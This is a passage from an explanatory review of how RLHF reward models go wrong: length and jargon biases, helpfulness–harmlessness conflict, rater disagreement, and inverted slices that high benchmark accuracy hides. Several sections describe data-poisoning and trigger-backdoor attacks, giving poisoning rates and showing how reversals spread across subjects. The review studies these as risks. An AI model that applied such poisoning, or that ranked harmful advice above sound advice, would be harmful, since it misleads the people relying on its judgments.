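| Stack (technical questions) | Users' upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversation) | Prompts asking for better or worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a mild imbalance that reward models amplify. The correlations alone do not prove a bias, since longer answers may often be better. But the model trained on WebGPT follows length most closely, even though its labels favour length least. This model also has the lowest accuracy, which fits the two-feature account. If it learned little about quality, length would have had more influence on its scores. Three datasets are too few to confirm the pattern.

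The margins during training provide more direct evidence. Singhal and colleagues averaged the margin on each training pair over several passes through the data, excluding the first. Most averages were close to zero, so the models were unsure about most pairs. When the researchers grouped the pairs by average margin, the share in which labellers had chosen the longer response rose steadily with the margin. The models were uncertain about pairs where length did little to predict the labellers' choice, while nearly all the strongly negative margins came from pairs in which labellers had chosen the shorter response and the model scored the longer one much higher.

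Apparent thoroughness can mislead a reward model in the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes reward models that Anthropic trained on conversations between crowdworkers and language models. The models reached 86% accuracy on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but one made three confident errors in which the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In the worst case, the user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a detailed answer with the wrong number of electors to one that said "I don't know" and suggested a search. People had written that example, whereas the training responses all came from language models, so its unfamiliarity may have contributed to the error.

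### Five features, tested one at a time

Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, so correlations cannot isolate the effect of length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used controlled rewrites to study five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add little;
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose;
- jargon, meaning unnecessary technical terms;
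- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add more of it. To add jargon, it turned a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A second rewrite produced a plain version, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Comparing the altered answer with the original would have mixed the effect of the feature with any other changes that rewriting introduces.

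They tested four reward models trained on the public Skywork collection, which Wang and colleagues also used for their Gemma models. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority verdict on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

A model can strongly prefer a feature without inverting the human ranking. The most extreme preference that Bharadwaj and colleagues highlight is for structure. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so models and people disagreed least on this feature.

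Disagreement above 50% means that accuracy is below 50%. Unusually, the rule that selects these slices, "one response is a vaguer rewrite of the other", does not depend on the human label. If the results held up on new pairs, reversing the model's verdicts in these slices would make them more accurate. But the evidence is not yet that strong. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, and averaging over four models helps little because they all judged the same pairs. The published averages imply that the rates for jargon and vagueness averaged less than 60%, unless disagreement over length was below 24%. Most raters could also declare a tie, and the measure counts ties as votes for the plain version, which inflates disagreement for a model that favours the altered one.

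Bharadwaj and colleagues next looked for the same features in 2,500 of the models' training pairs. When only one response had a list-like structure, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. One possible reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, while the rewrites add only the terms. The researchers suggest another reason, that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs.

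Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and winning the comparison was weakly negative when people judged (−0.12) and moderately positive when a reward model did (+0.36).

The account fits jargon better than vagueness. The models favoured vague answers much more often than people did, but people's preferences about vagueness were similar in the training data and in the rewritten pairs. A simple imbalance in the labels therefore may not explain why the models learned to favour vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labellers penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

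### Objectives that conflict

Some features of a response are good under one kind of prompt and bad under another. For example, doing what the user asks is usually right when the request is ordinary and wrong when it is dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (2023) illustrates this with two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. The fuller and better organised answer is more helpful and should therefore rank lower on harmlessness.

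Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which was then labelled as rejected. The researchers trained reward models of several sizes on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 percentage points.

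Models trained only on helpfulness scored "significantly worse than chance" on harmlessness, and models trained only on harmlessness did equally badly on helpfulness. The two-feature formula explains both results if compliance takes the place of length. Helpfulness data gives compliance a positive weight, which pushes the margin below zero on dangerous requests because the better response is the less compliant one. Harmlessness data gives compliance a negative weight, which pushes the margin below zero on ordinary requests, where the more compliant response is better.

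Unlike the RM-Bench inversions, this one occurs on responses that nobody rewrote, and the kind of conversation alone defines the slice. Training on both datasets restored good accuracy on each. Bai and colleagues suggest that the mixed models first classify the request and then score responses accordingly, which would make b in the formula a function of the prompt.

Larger models handled the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness better. Increasing the weight of the harmlessness loss tenfold lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). Some tension remained in later models. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that strong models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness.

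In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) later found chance-level scores instead of inversion on the same data. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs according to the opposite objective, to keep the model from inferring the objective from the prompt, and trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B.

| Training labels | Preferred a jailbroken answer to a safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
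|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The jailbreak test had 187 pairs, so 52.4% is within one standard error of chance. The harmlessness-only model was also at chance on helpfulness, where Bai and colleagues had found an inversion. The relabelling probably explains the difference. It meant that the harmlessness-only model was trained on many ordinary requests, for which a refusal is not reliably the less harmful response, so the model was less likely to learn that refusing is always better.

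Mixing the objectives still caused errors when the prompt did not make clear which one applied. The combined model ranked the jailbroken answer higher about seven times as often as the harmlessness-only model did.

### Raters who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the objective in their experiment or the identity of the rater. In their illustration, a college-admissions chatbot learns to play down a US grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off.

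Bradley-Terry training here ranks responses by their average share of wins, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a model flexible enough to give each response any score.

Their proof of a related result includes an example with three responses that we can restate as a vote among 100 raters. Sixty of them value response A at 10, and the other forty value it at 0. Ninety value B at 3, and ten value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. Each rater compares every pair and picks the response they value more:

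| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 90 to 10 |

A wins 120 votes in total, B wins 130 and C wins 50. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A's average value is 6 against B's 2.8. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts A about 0.15 below B, which corresponds to a 46% chance of beating B, compared with A's actual share of 60%.

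The model therefore agrees with only 40% of the votes it learned from that compare A with B. This happens because each response gets a single score that has to fit all its comparisons at once, and B's easy wins over C raise its score above A's. More data would not help, and no rater made a mistake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that training still ranks responses correctly by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, under mild conditions on that variation. Training can reverse the ranking when raters disagree much more about some responses than about others, as they do about A.

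We can rarely use public datasets to check how often pooled preferences invert a ranking, because that requires many raters' votes on the same pairs and some record of who the raters were. The vote count shows that this can happen, but not that it caused any of the inversions measured so far.

### Inversions that the account does not explain

The two-feature account explains the broad pattern in RM-Bench, including the high safety scores, because the quality term can outweigh the style term when responses differ greatly in content. It also explains why accuracy on whole subjects usually stays above 50%, since a feature that predicts the better response in most pairs raises the average.

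The weight a reward model gives a feature can vary with context, though. The RM-Bench model trained on Nectar scored elaborate answers higher in chat and plain ones higher in maths, so its weight on style must have changed sign with the subject. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did worse in maths when the correct answer was padded, which suggests a negative weight on length. But the rewards of one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2. It may reward length that adds information and penalise padding.

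The lower scores for padded answers probably come from data curated to discourage length. This fits the explanation if, after curation, shorter answers won more often in pairs that were otherwise similar.

Balancing the data does not always remove a bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded training pairs until longer responses won and lost equally often at each size of length difference. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 for WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 for Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 for RLCD. An imbalance in how often longer responses win therefore cannot be the whole cause. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which length correctly predicts the preferred response, have an outsized influence on training.

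Sycophancy may not be a separate term in the score. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreement by deleting one direction from the models' internal representations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing helpful agreement or causing other trade-offs. The models seem to represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways, whereas the formula treats them as independent.

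The account covers the programs with misleading comments if words of praise tended to accompany chosen responses in the training data, which is plausible but still a guess. On the cipher pairs, the other nine models stayed above chance, so surface features did not generally favour the worse response, and GRM-Llama3-8B's reversal needs some other explanation.

Memorised label noise is one possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that had fitted noisy training labels perfectly. A model can fit such labels by giving small weights to many irrelevant features. If those features shift against the weights in new inputs, the small effects add up and can outweigh the real signal.

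In their experiments, which included more than 400 models trained on satellite images, the noisy-label models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on shifted data. This pattern did not appear when there was a misleading feature but no label noise, or when training stopped before the model had memorised the noisy labels. Reward model training often stops that early. Bai and colleagues, for example, typically trained theirs for a single pass through the data, which leaves little chance to memorise individual labels.

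## Can a small amount of bad data reverse a reward model in chosen areas?

A thousand mislabelled pairs can reverse a strong reward model's ranking of sound and harmful advice. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models on such pairs from a single subject, and the reversal spread to seven subjects the pairs did not cover. Someone who supplies bad data can therefore cause a reversal but has little control over which other subjects it affects.

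### Harmful advice on one subject

Earlier work on language models found "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. Puri and Prakash tested whether the same happens in reward models. They started from two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 1,000 medical prompts and 1,000 financial ones, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. The researchers labelled the harmful answer "chosen" in every pair and trained separate reward models on each subject. In one medical pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. Both answers recognise a febrile seizure, but the sound one says a doctor must see the child that day, while the harmful one says an emergency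 visit is usually unnecessary.

The two answers in a pair had similar lengths and amounts of hedging, so neither feature could explain a reversal. The users in the prompts stated no beliefs or plans, which rules out sycophancy. For the test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 799 new pairs on eight subjects, so the reward models could not rely on DeepSeek's style.

Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled "chosen". The control shows what narrow training does when the labels do not favour harm.

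Before this training, the Llama-based model scored the sound answer higher in every test pair. Afterwards, it scored the harmful answer higher in the following shares of pairs:

| Subject of the test pairs | Politeness control | Trained on medical pairs | Trained on financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Financial | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home and DIY safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
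| Legal | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Medical | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| All | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

Pairwise accuracy therefore fell from 100% to 12.4% after the medical training and to 2.4% after the financial training. (The paper elsewhere gives 95.5% as the financial model's overall preference for harm, but its results by subject average 97.6%.) The Qwen-based model favoured the harmful answer in 91.5% and 95.7% of pairs, respectively. The only result near chance was the medical model's 55% on relationships.

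The control's 9.5% probably comes from differences other than politeness. Its "chosen" answers were longer, more hedged and often less specific, and the harmful test answers also contained more hedging than the sound ones.

One thousand pairs is tiny compared with the 26 million on which the developers had trained the Skywork models. But Puri and Prakash trained the models on the bad pairs alone in a final stage, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 bad pairs scattered among millions of good ones would have a similar effect. They also ran most versions of the experiment only once, with a single amount of bad data.

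### Where the reversal stopped

The reversal carried over only partly to eight open-ended questions from the earlier work on emergent misalignment. The Llama-based models favoured the harmful answer in 16.9% of the answer pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 23.7% and 51.0% for the Qwen-based models.

The last of these averages covers a wide range of results. The Qwen-based financial model favoured the harmful answer in all 100 pairs about a husband and in 98 of 100 about making a quick buck, but in only 13 of 100 about historical figures. The reversal may have spread to the first two questions because they are closer to ordinary requests for advice.

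On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based models' Safety scores fell from 96.3% by 6.6 points after financial training and by 11.0 points after medical training. The Qwen-based models lost about 12 points. All four models stayed above 80% on a test where guessing scores 25%. Puri and Prakash infer that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

Every test pair contained one sound answer and one harmful one, so the results do not show how these models would rank two sound answers. Both reward models came from one developer, and the training and test prompts came from the same writing procedure. Other reward models, or human-written advice, might give different results.

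### How the order flips inside the model

Puri and Prakash traced the reversal to the internal state from which a reward model computes its score. This state is a long list of numbers, h, that the network produces at the last token of the text. The output layer holds another list of the same length, w. If we treat both as arrows in space, with α as the angle between them, then

r = |w| × |h| × cos α.

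The score is positive when α is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°. In the Llama-based model, w has a length of about 0.99 and h about 145. Before the new training, the average state for a sound answer was at 77.9° to w, which gives a score of about 30. The average state for a harmful answer was at 92.8°, which gives about −7. The difference of 37 is consistent with the average margin on the test pairs.

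| Llama-based model | Angle for sound answers | Angle for harmful answers | Average margin for the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Medical | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Financial | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

All three kinds of training moved the states closer together. The angle between the states for sound and harmful answers to the same prompt shrank from 27.6° to between 3.5° and 4.0°, in the control as much as in the other two. In the Qwen-based model, it shrank from 31.3° to about 12° with harmful labels and 8° in the control. Puri and Prakash call this compression, and it reduces the margin without changing its sign.

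Only the harmful labels changed the order. They rotated the harmful states, leaving them 1.05° closer to w than the sound states after medical training and 1.42° closer after financial training. Near a right angle, each degree changes the reward by about 2.5 points, which accounts for the margins of −2.6 and −3.6. These margins are much smaller than the original 37, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a margin of −2.6 means the harmful answer has a 93% chance of being preferred. The output layer rotated by less than half a degree.

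The compression also came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, or 160 pairs, the gap between the sound and harmful angles had shrunk by 70% in the Llama-based model and 60% in the Qwen-based one, but the models scored the harmful answer higher in only 0.3% to 8.1% of pairs. The remaining gap was 3° or 4°, so a small rotation was then enough to reverse the order.

The experiment does not show that compression is necessary for rankings to reverse. Testing this would require a training method that keeps the original margins large while the labels favour harm. Some evidence already suggests that rankings can reverse without compression, because language models trained on the same pairs with DPO also shifted towards the harmful answers while their internal states moved further apart. In the Llama model, the angle grew from 19.0° to more than 50°.

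### Language models trained on the same pairs

Puri and Prakash compared the reward models with the language models they were built on. They trained each language model in two ways, by having it imitate the harmful answers and by running DPO on the full pairs. Because a language model doesn't output a score, Puri and Prakash counted it as favouring whichever answer it gave the higher average probability per token. The table shows the share of test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful answer.

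| Base model and subject | Language model before training | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models started at 0% and still ended with the strongest preference for harm in every row. Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable. However, the two measurements are not equivalent, because the training acts directly on a reward model's score, whereas a language model normally writes answers rather than ranking finished ones.

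The language models' writing changed less than their rankings. After imitation training, between 1.2% and 8% of their responses to the open-ended questions were misaligned, and after DPO none of 800 were. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that language models trained by DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but that this carried over only partly to what they wrote.

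Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against their reversed reward models, so the effect on a policy is a separate question.

### Random and concentrated label errors

Bad labels usually arrive mixed with good ones. In the label-swapping experiment by Wu, random swaps lowered the smaller model's pairwise accuracy as follows:

| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
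| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model, but its accuracy barely changed because the new errors and new correct rankings nearly cancelled out. Some of these differences might also appear between two clean training runs. The larger model was more robust. Halving its average margin required swapping 32.6% of labels, twice the share required for the smaller model.

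*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for random labels in graded data, where each label records how strongly a person prefers one response. The average score on RewardBench was 80.4% when random labels replaced a quarter of the originals and 75.7% when they replaced half. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when every label was random. Replacing a label with a random one is milder than reversing it, because the random label can still be right.

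These experiments show that training averages out errors spread evenly over the data, but they do not give a safe level of error for any particular slice. Suppose people prefer response A to B 80% of the time, and someone swaps 10% of all labels. If the swaps fall evenly, the labels still favour A 74% of the time. If they all fall on one tenth of the data, the labels there favour A only 20% of the time. The best-fitting reward margin in that tenth goes from 1.39 to −1.39, while the other nine tenths keep their original labels.

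Wu also tested errors concentrated by margin. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the closest calls, nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. In the smaller model, swapping the small-margin pairs changed 40% of verdicts, and swapping the large-margin pairs changed 23%. The location of the errors clearly matters, but these groups are not subject areas, and a destroyed signal means accuracy near chance rather than an inversion.

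Entezami and Naseh (2025) ran the closest test by topic in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*. They took 6,192 preference pairs and swapped the labels only in the quarter that an automatic classifier flagged as containing hate speech. Accuracy on a general test set fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for a reward model built on DistilBERT and from 66.7% to 63.4% for one built on GPT-2. Both base models are very small by current standards.

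Entezami and Naseh did not report accuracy on the hate speech pairs separately. If such pairs also made up a quarter of the test set and accounted for the entire drop in accuracy, the DistilBERT model would have scored about 39% on them and the other model about 53%. By that rough estimate, only the DistilBERT model was inverted, and neither model had fully learned the swapped labels.

The researchers also found that the poisoned models gave higher rewards on average than the clean ones to a collection of texts related to hate speech. This is further evidence of corruption, but it does not show that the poisoned models rank hateful responses above harmless ones.

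Concentrated errors can arise without an attacker. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions may be biased in the same direction on certain kinds of prompt. A reward model would probably learn this bias, because averaging over more raters does not remove it. In the paper's worked example, the bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%. A shift that small can reverse only pairs that are already close to a tie, so the strong inversions seen elsewhere would require a much larger one.

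A reward model can also reverse in a subject that has only clean labels. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, seven of the eight subjects had no bad labels, but the model still reversed in most of those seven.

### Reversal only when a trigger is present

An attacker can also tie the reversal to a trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt. The model then ranks responses normally unless the trigger appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

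An early demonstration came from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and labels the harmful response as the better one. The table shows the accuracy of their reward model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,200 test pairs:

| Share of training pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
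|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

At a rate of 0.5%, the attack used only 212 pairs, yet accuracy with the trigger fell about seven standard errors below chance. Random swaps at that rate would have had almost no effect. In the attack, every training prompt with the trigger had a swapped label, so the labels were all wrong within a slice that the model could easily recognise. Larger size did not prevent this, since accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1% in a model with 13 billion parameters at the same rate.

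This reversal also spread beyond the subject of the bad pairs. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about one harmful topic, such as murder, 1% of the data was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy with the trigger to 36.3% on the general test set.

At the highest poisoning rate, the trigger works almost like a change of sign. Exactly reversing a model that is 74.1% accurate would give 25.9%, and the measured accuracy was 27.2%. A later test of the published model, in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), supports this reading. Adding the trigger to pairs the model had ranked correctly reversed 92.5% of its rankings on harmlessness and 96.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, even though the poisoned pairs had concerned only harmlessness.

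The trigger can be a natural kind of input instead of a secret word. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used violent requests written in an angry tone, and the effect carried over to angry phrasings absent from the training data. *GREAT* trained the language model directly with DPO, so it did not test a separate reward model.

Passing a backdoor on to a policy was harder. Rando and Tramèr generally had to poison about 5% of the data before the language model trained with the reward model also responded to the trigger.

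### Supply-chain risk

Developers often download reward models from public repositories and use them unchanged, so they would inherit any reversal that someone else's data had introduced. Benchmark scores offer limited protection. Puri and Prakash's reversed Llama-based models scored 79.0% and 78.5% overall on RewardBench 2, above the untouched Qwen-based model's 77.9%, so a developer who chose between them by overall score would pick a reversed model.

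Training software could also introduce the bad data. In the attack that Entezami and Naseh describe, a user uploads sound data to a dishonest training platform, which then swaps the labels. They note that one open-source library for this kind of training has more than 8 million downloads, but they do not suggest that anyone has tampered with it.

Similar risks may now apply to image generators. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) surveyed 14 popular models and found that all those with public technical reports since August 2025 had been trained on human preferences. The paper assumes that an attacker can reach the people who label the data, but acknowledges that it cannot verify this.

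The evidence for deliberate poisoning comes from experiments, and none of these studies documents a poisoned reward model in commercial use. But preference data has already been corrupted by accident. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Fixing the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only when they inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

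## Why does a high overall accuracy not reveal the problem?

Overall accuracy is an average, so a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can score well even if it ranks a small part of them backwards. For example, the reversed models that Puri and Prakash trained still scored about 79% on RewardBench 2.

### How large a slice can hide

Suppose a slice makes up a share w of the test pairs. If the model's accuracy is a on the slice and b on all other pairs, its overall accuracy is

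A = wa + (1 − w)b.

Since b cannot exceed 1, A is at most wa + 1 − w. Rearranging gives the largest slice that can hide behind a given overall accuracy:

w ≤ (1 − A) / (1 − a).

The largest share of the data that an inverted slice can make up is the overall error rate divided by the error rate on the slice. A model with 90% overall accuracy can have 30% accuracy on up to 0.10/0.70 = 14.3% of the pairs. A model with 95% overall accuracy can be wrong on every pair in a slice that makes up 5% of the data.

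| Overall accuracy | Largest slice with 50% accuracy | With 30% accuracy | With 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 35.7% | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 7.1% | 5% |
| 99% | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |

An inverted slice has an accuracy below 50%, so its share of the data must be less than twice the overall error rate. The share can approach that limit only if the model makes almost no errors elsewhere. If the model ranks 93% of the other pairs correctly and overall accuracy is 90%, a slice with 30% accuracy makes up only 4.8% of the data.

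The share w is the slice's share of the test set, which may differ greatly from its share of actual use. Suppose a model is wrong on every pair in a slice that makes up 5% of the test set and right on all the others, so it scores 95% overall. If half the requests in a developer's product belong to that slice, the model's accuracy in the product will be 50%.

### Too few test pairs

A subdomain has little effect on average accuracy if the test set contains few examples of it. Of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, only 160 test precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues weight the benchmark's six domains equally, so these prompts account for 16.7% of the overall score. If every prompt counted equally, they would account for 8.6%.

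One reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scores 76.7% overall but 37.2% on the 160 prompts that test precise instructions. If it had failed all 160, its overall score would still have been 70.5%. Random guessing would score 25% on these prompts, so the model is weak on them rather than inverted, but the overall score would hide an inversion in the same way.

Chance variation can also hide an inversion in a small subdomain. On a test of 3,000 pairs, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.55 points. Reversing the model's rankings on 1% of the pairs would reduce accuracy on those pairs from 90% to 10%, but it would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points, which is less than two standard errors.

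### No test pairs at all

If a test set contains no pairs from a subdomain, the model's accuracy there doesn't affect the score. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 with 84.1%. It used language models to rewrite responses, adding or removing one attribute, then compared the reward model's scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts.

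On questions about invented events, the reward model scored answers with made-up details 2.52 points higher on average, but Claude preferred those answers in only 15.6% of pairs. When users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics, the reward model also tended to give higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words.

The model scores 84.6% in RewardBench 2's factual accuracy domain, but none of the benchmark's six domains specifically targets invented events or odd spacing. The model may well be inverted on these pairs, though an average score difference cannot establish this, because a few large differences can outweigh many small ones in the other direction.

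### Opposite errors that cancel

An average can also look neutral because a model's opposite biases on different slices cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found this in tests of social stereotypes. They studied five leading reward models in depth and ran the same tests on 27 models, some of them language models trained with DPO.

One test used StereoSet, a dataset in which each opening sentence has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. After a sentence about a Hispanic professor, for example, the stereotypical continuation says he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one says he is a legal citizen. The test has 976 pairs about race, 827 about professions, 242 about gender and 78 about religion.

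Ghazaryan and Dönmez report the results as log-odds, the logarithm of the number of anti-stereotypical choices divided by the number of stereotypical ones. Converted to percentages, the models chose the anti-stereotypical continuation this often:

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49.1% | 36.4% | 42.2% | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47.5% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 56.2% | 56.4% |
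| ArmoRM-8B | 45.7% | 33.5% | 39.2% | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 44.7% | 35.9% | 39.7% | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59.2% | 47.9% | 52.3% | 67.2% | 66.7% |

Skywork-8B favours stereotypes about gender and professions and avoids those about race and religion. Each of these two groups makes up about half of the test, so the opposite preferences cancel out and the overall average is almost perfectly neutral. A different mix of pairs would have given a different average.

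For each of gender, profession and race, four of the five models showed a preference too large to be explained by chance. The religion results are less certain because there are few pairs, and only InternLM2-7B's preference clearly differs from 50%.

If we count the anti-stereotypical continuation as correct, every model except InternLM2-7B is inverted on gender and profession. If a fair model should instead have no preference, these models have a bias in each direction. Either way, an average near 50% is not evidence of neutrality.

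The pattern extends beyond these five models. Among the 16 dedicated reward models in the pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category. On race, seven significantly favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also reports stereotyping on StereoSet, but the direction varied between reward models.

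Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to be less biased in some categories but not in others. Across 24 models, the score on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics. Its correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender. The gender figure could be due to chance, and it rose to 0.18 when Ghazaryan and Dönmez included only dedicated reward models. The correlations for race and religion came largely from differences between families of base models, so improving a model's benchmark score would not necessarily reduce its bias.

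Some models penalized stereotypes so heavily that they scored irrelevant text higher. Given a relevant but stereotypical continuation and an unrelated sentence, four of the five models scored the relevant one higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56% of pairs, and OffsetBias-8B, which its developers had trained on data designed to reduce bias, did so in 69%.

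The wording of the prompt affected this result. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B chose the unrelated sentence in only about 13% of pairs, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations disappeared. The directions of the gender, profession and race biases were more stable across the five models.

Overall accuracy can also hide changes within a single model, because new errors and new correct verdicts cancel out. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the training labels changed more than a tenth of the verdicts but barely changed accuracy.

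### Accuracy ignores margins

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so it does not separate mild errors from confident ones. A margin of −0.1 gives the better response a 47.5% chance of being preferred, and a margin of −5 gives it less than 1%, yet each counts as one error.

RewardBench 2 includes one domain, Ties, that takes score margins into account. Each question in Ties has several equally good correct answers. A model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones.

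Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 72.9% on Ties, compared with 86.2% for INF-ORM-70B, but it beats INF-ORM-70B in four of the other five domains. Part of the Ties score is ordinary accuracy, so margins may not explain the whole difference on Ties.

Replacing accuracy with the average margin would make reward models hard to compare, because each has its own scale. In a test that changed only the gender of pronouns, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found an average absolute score difference per occupation of 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B and 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B. Most of that gap reflects the models' different scales rather than the strength of their bias.

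### Does benchmark accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Developers care about reward model accuracy mainly because they expect a more accurate model to produce a better policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of swapped labels. Each model in turn served as the reference, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The researchers optimised a policy for each substitute and measured how much of the improvement available from the reference that policy achieved.

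The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

RewardBench 2 showed a larger gap between using reward models to select responses and using them to train policies. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies if they suited the training setup. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of base models, even if the reward model scored high.

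Later studies mostly found weak correlations for reinforcement learning:

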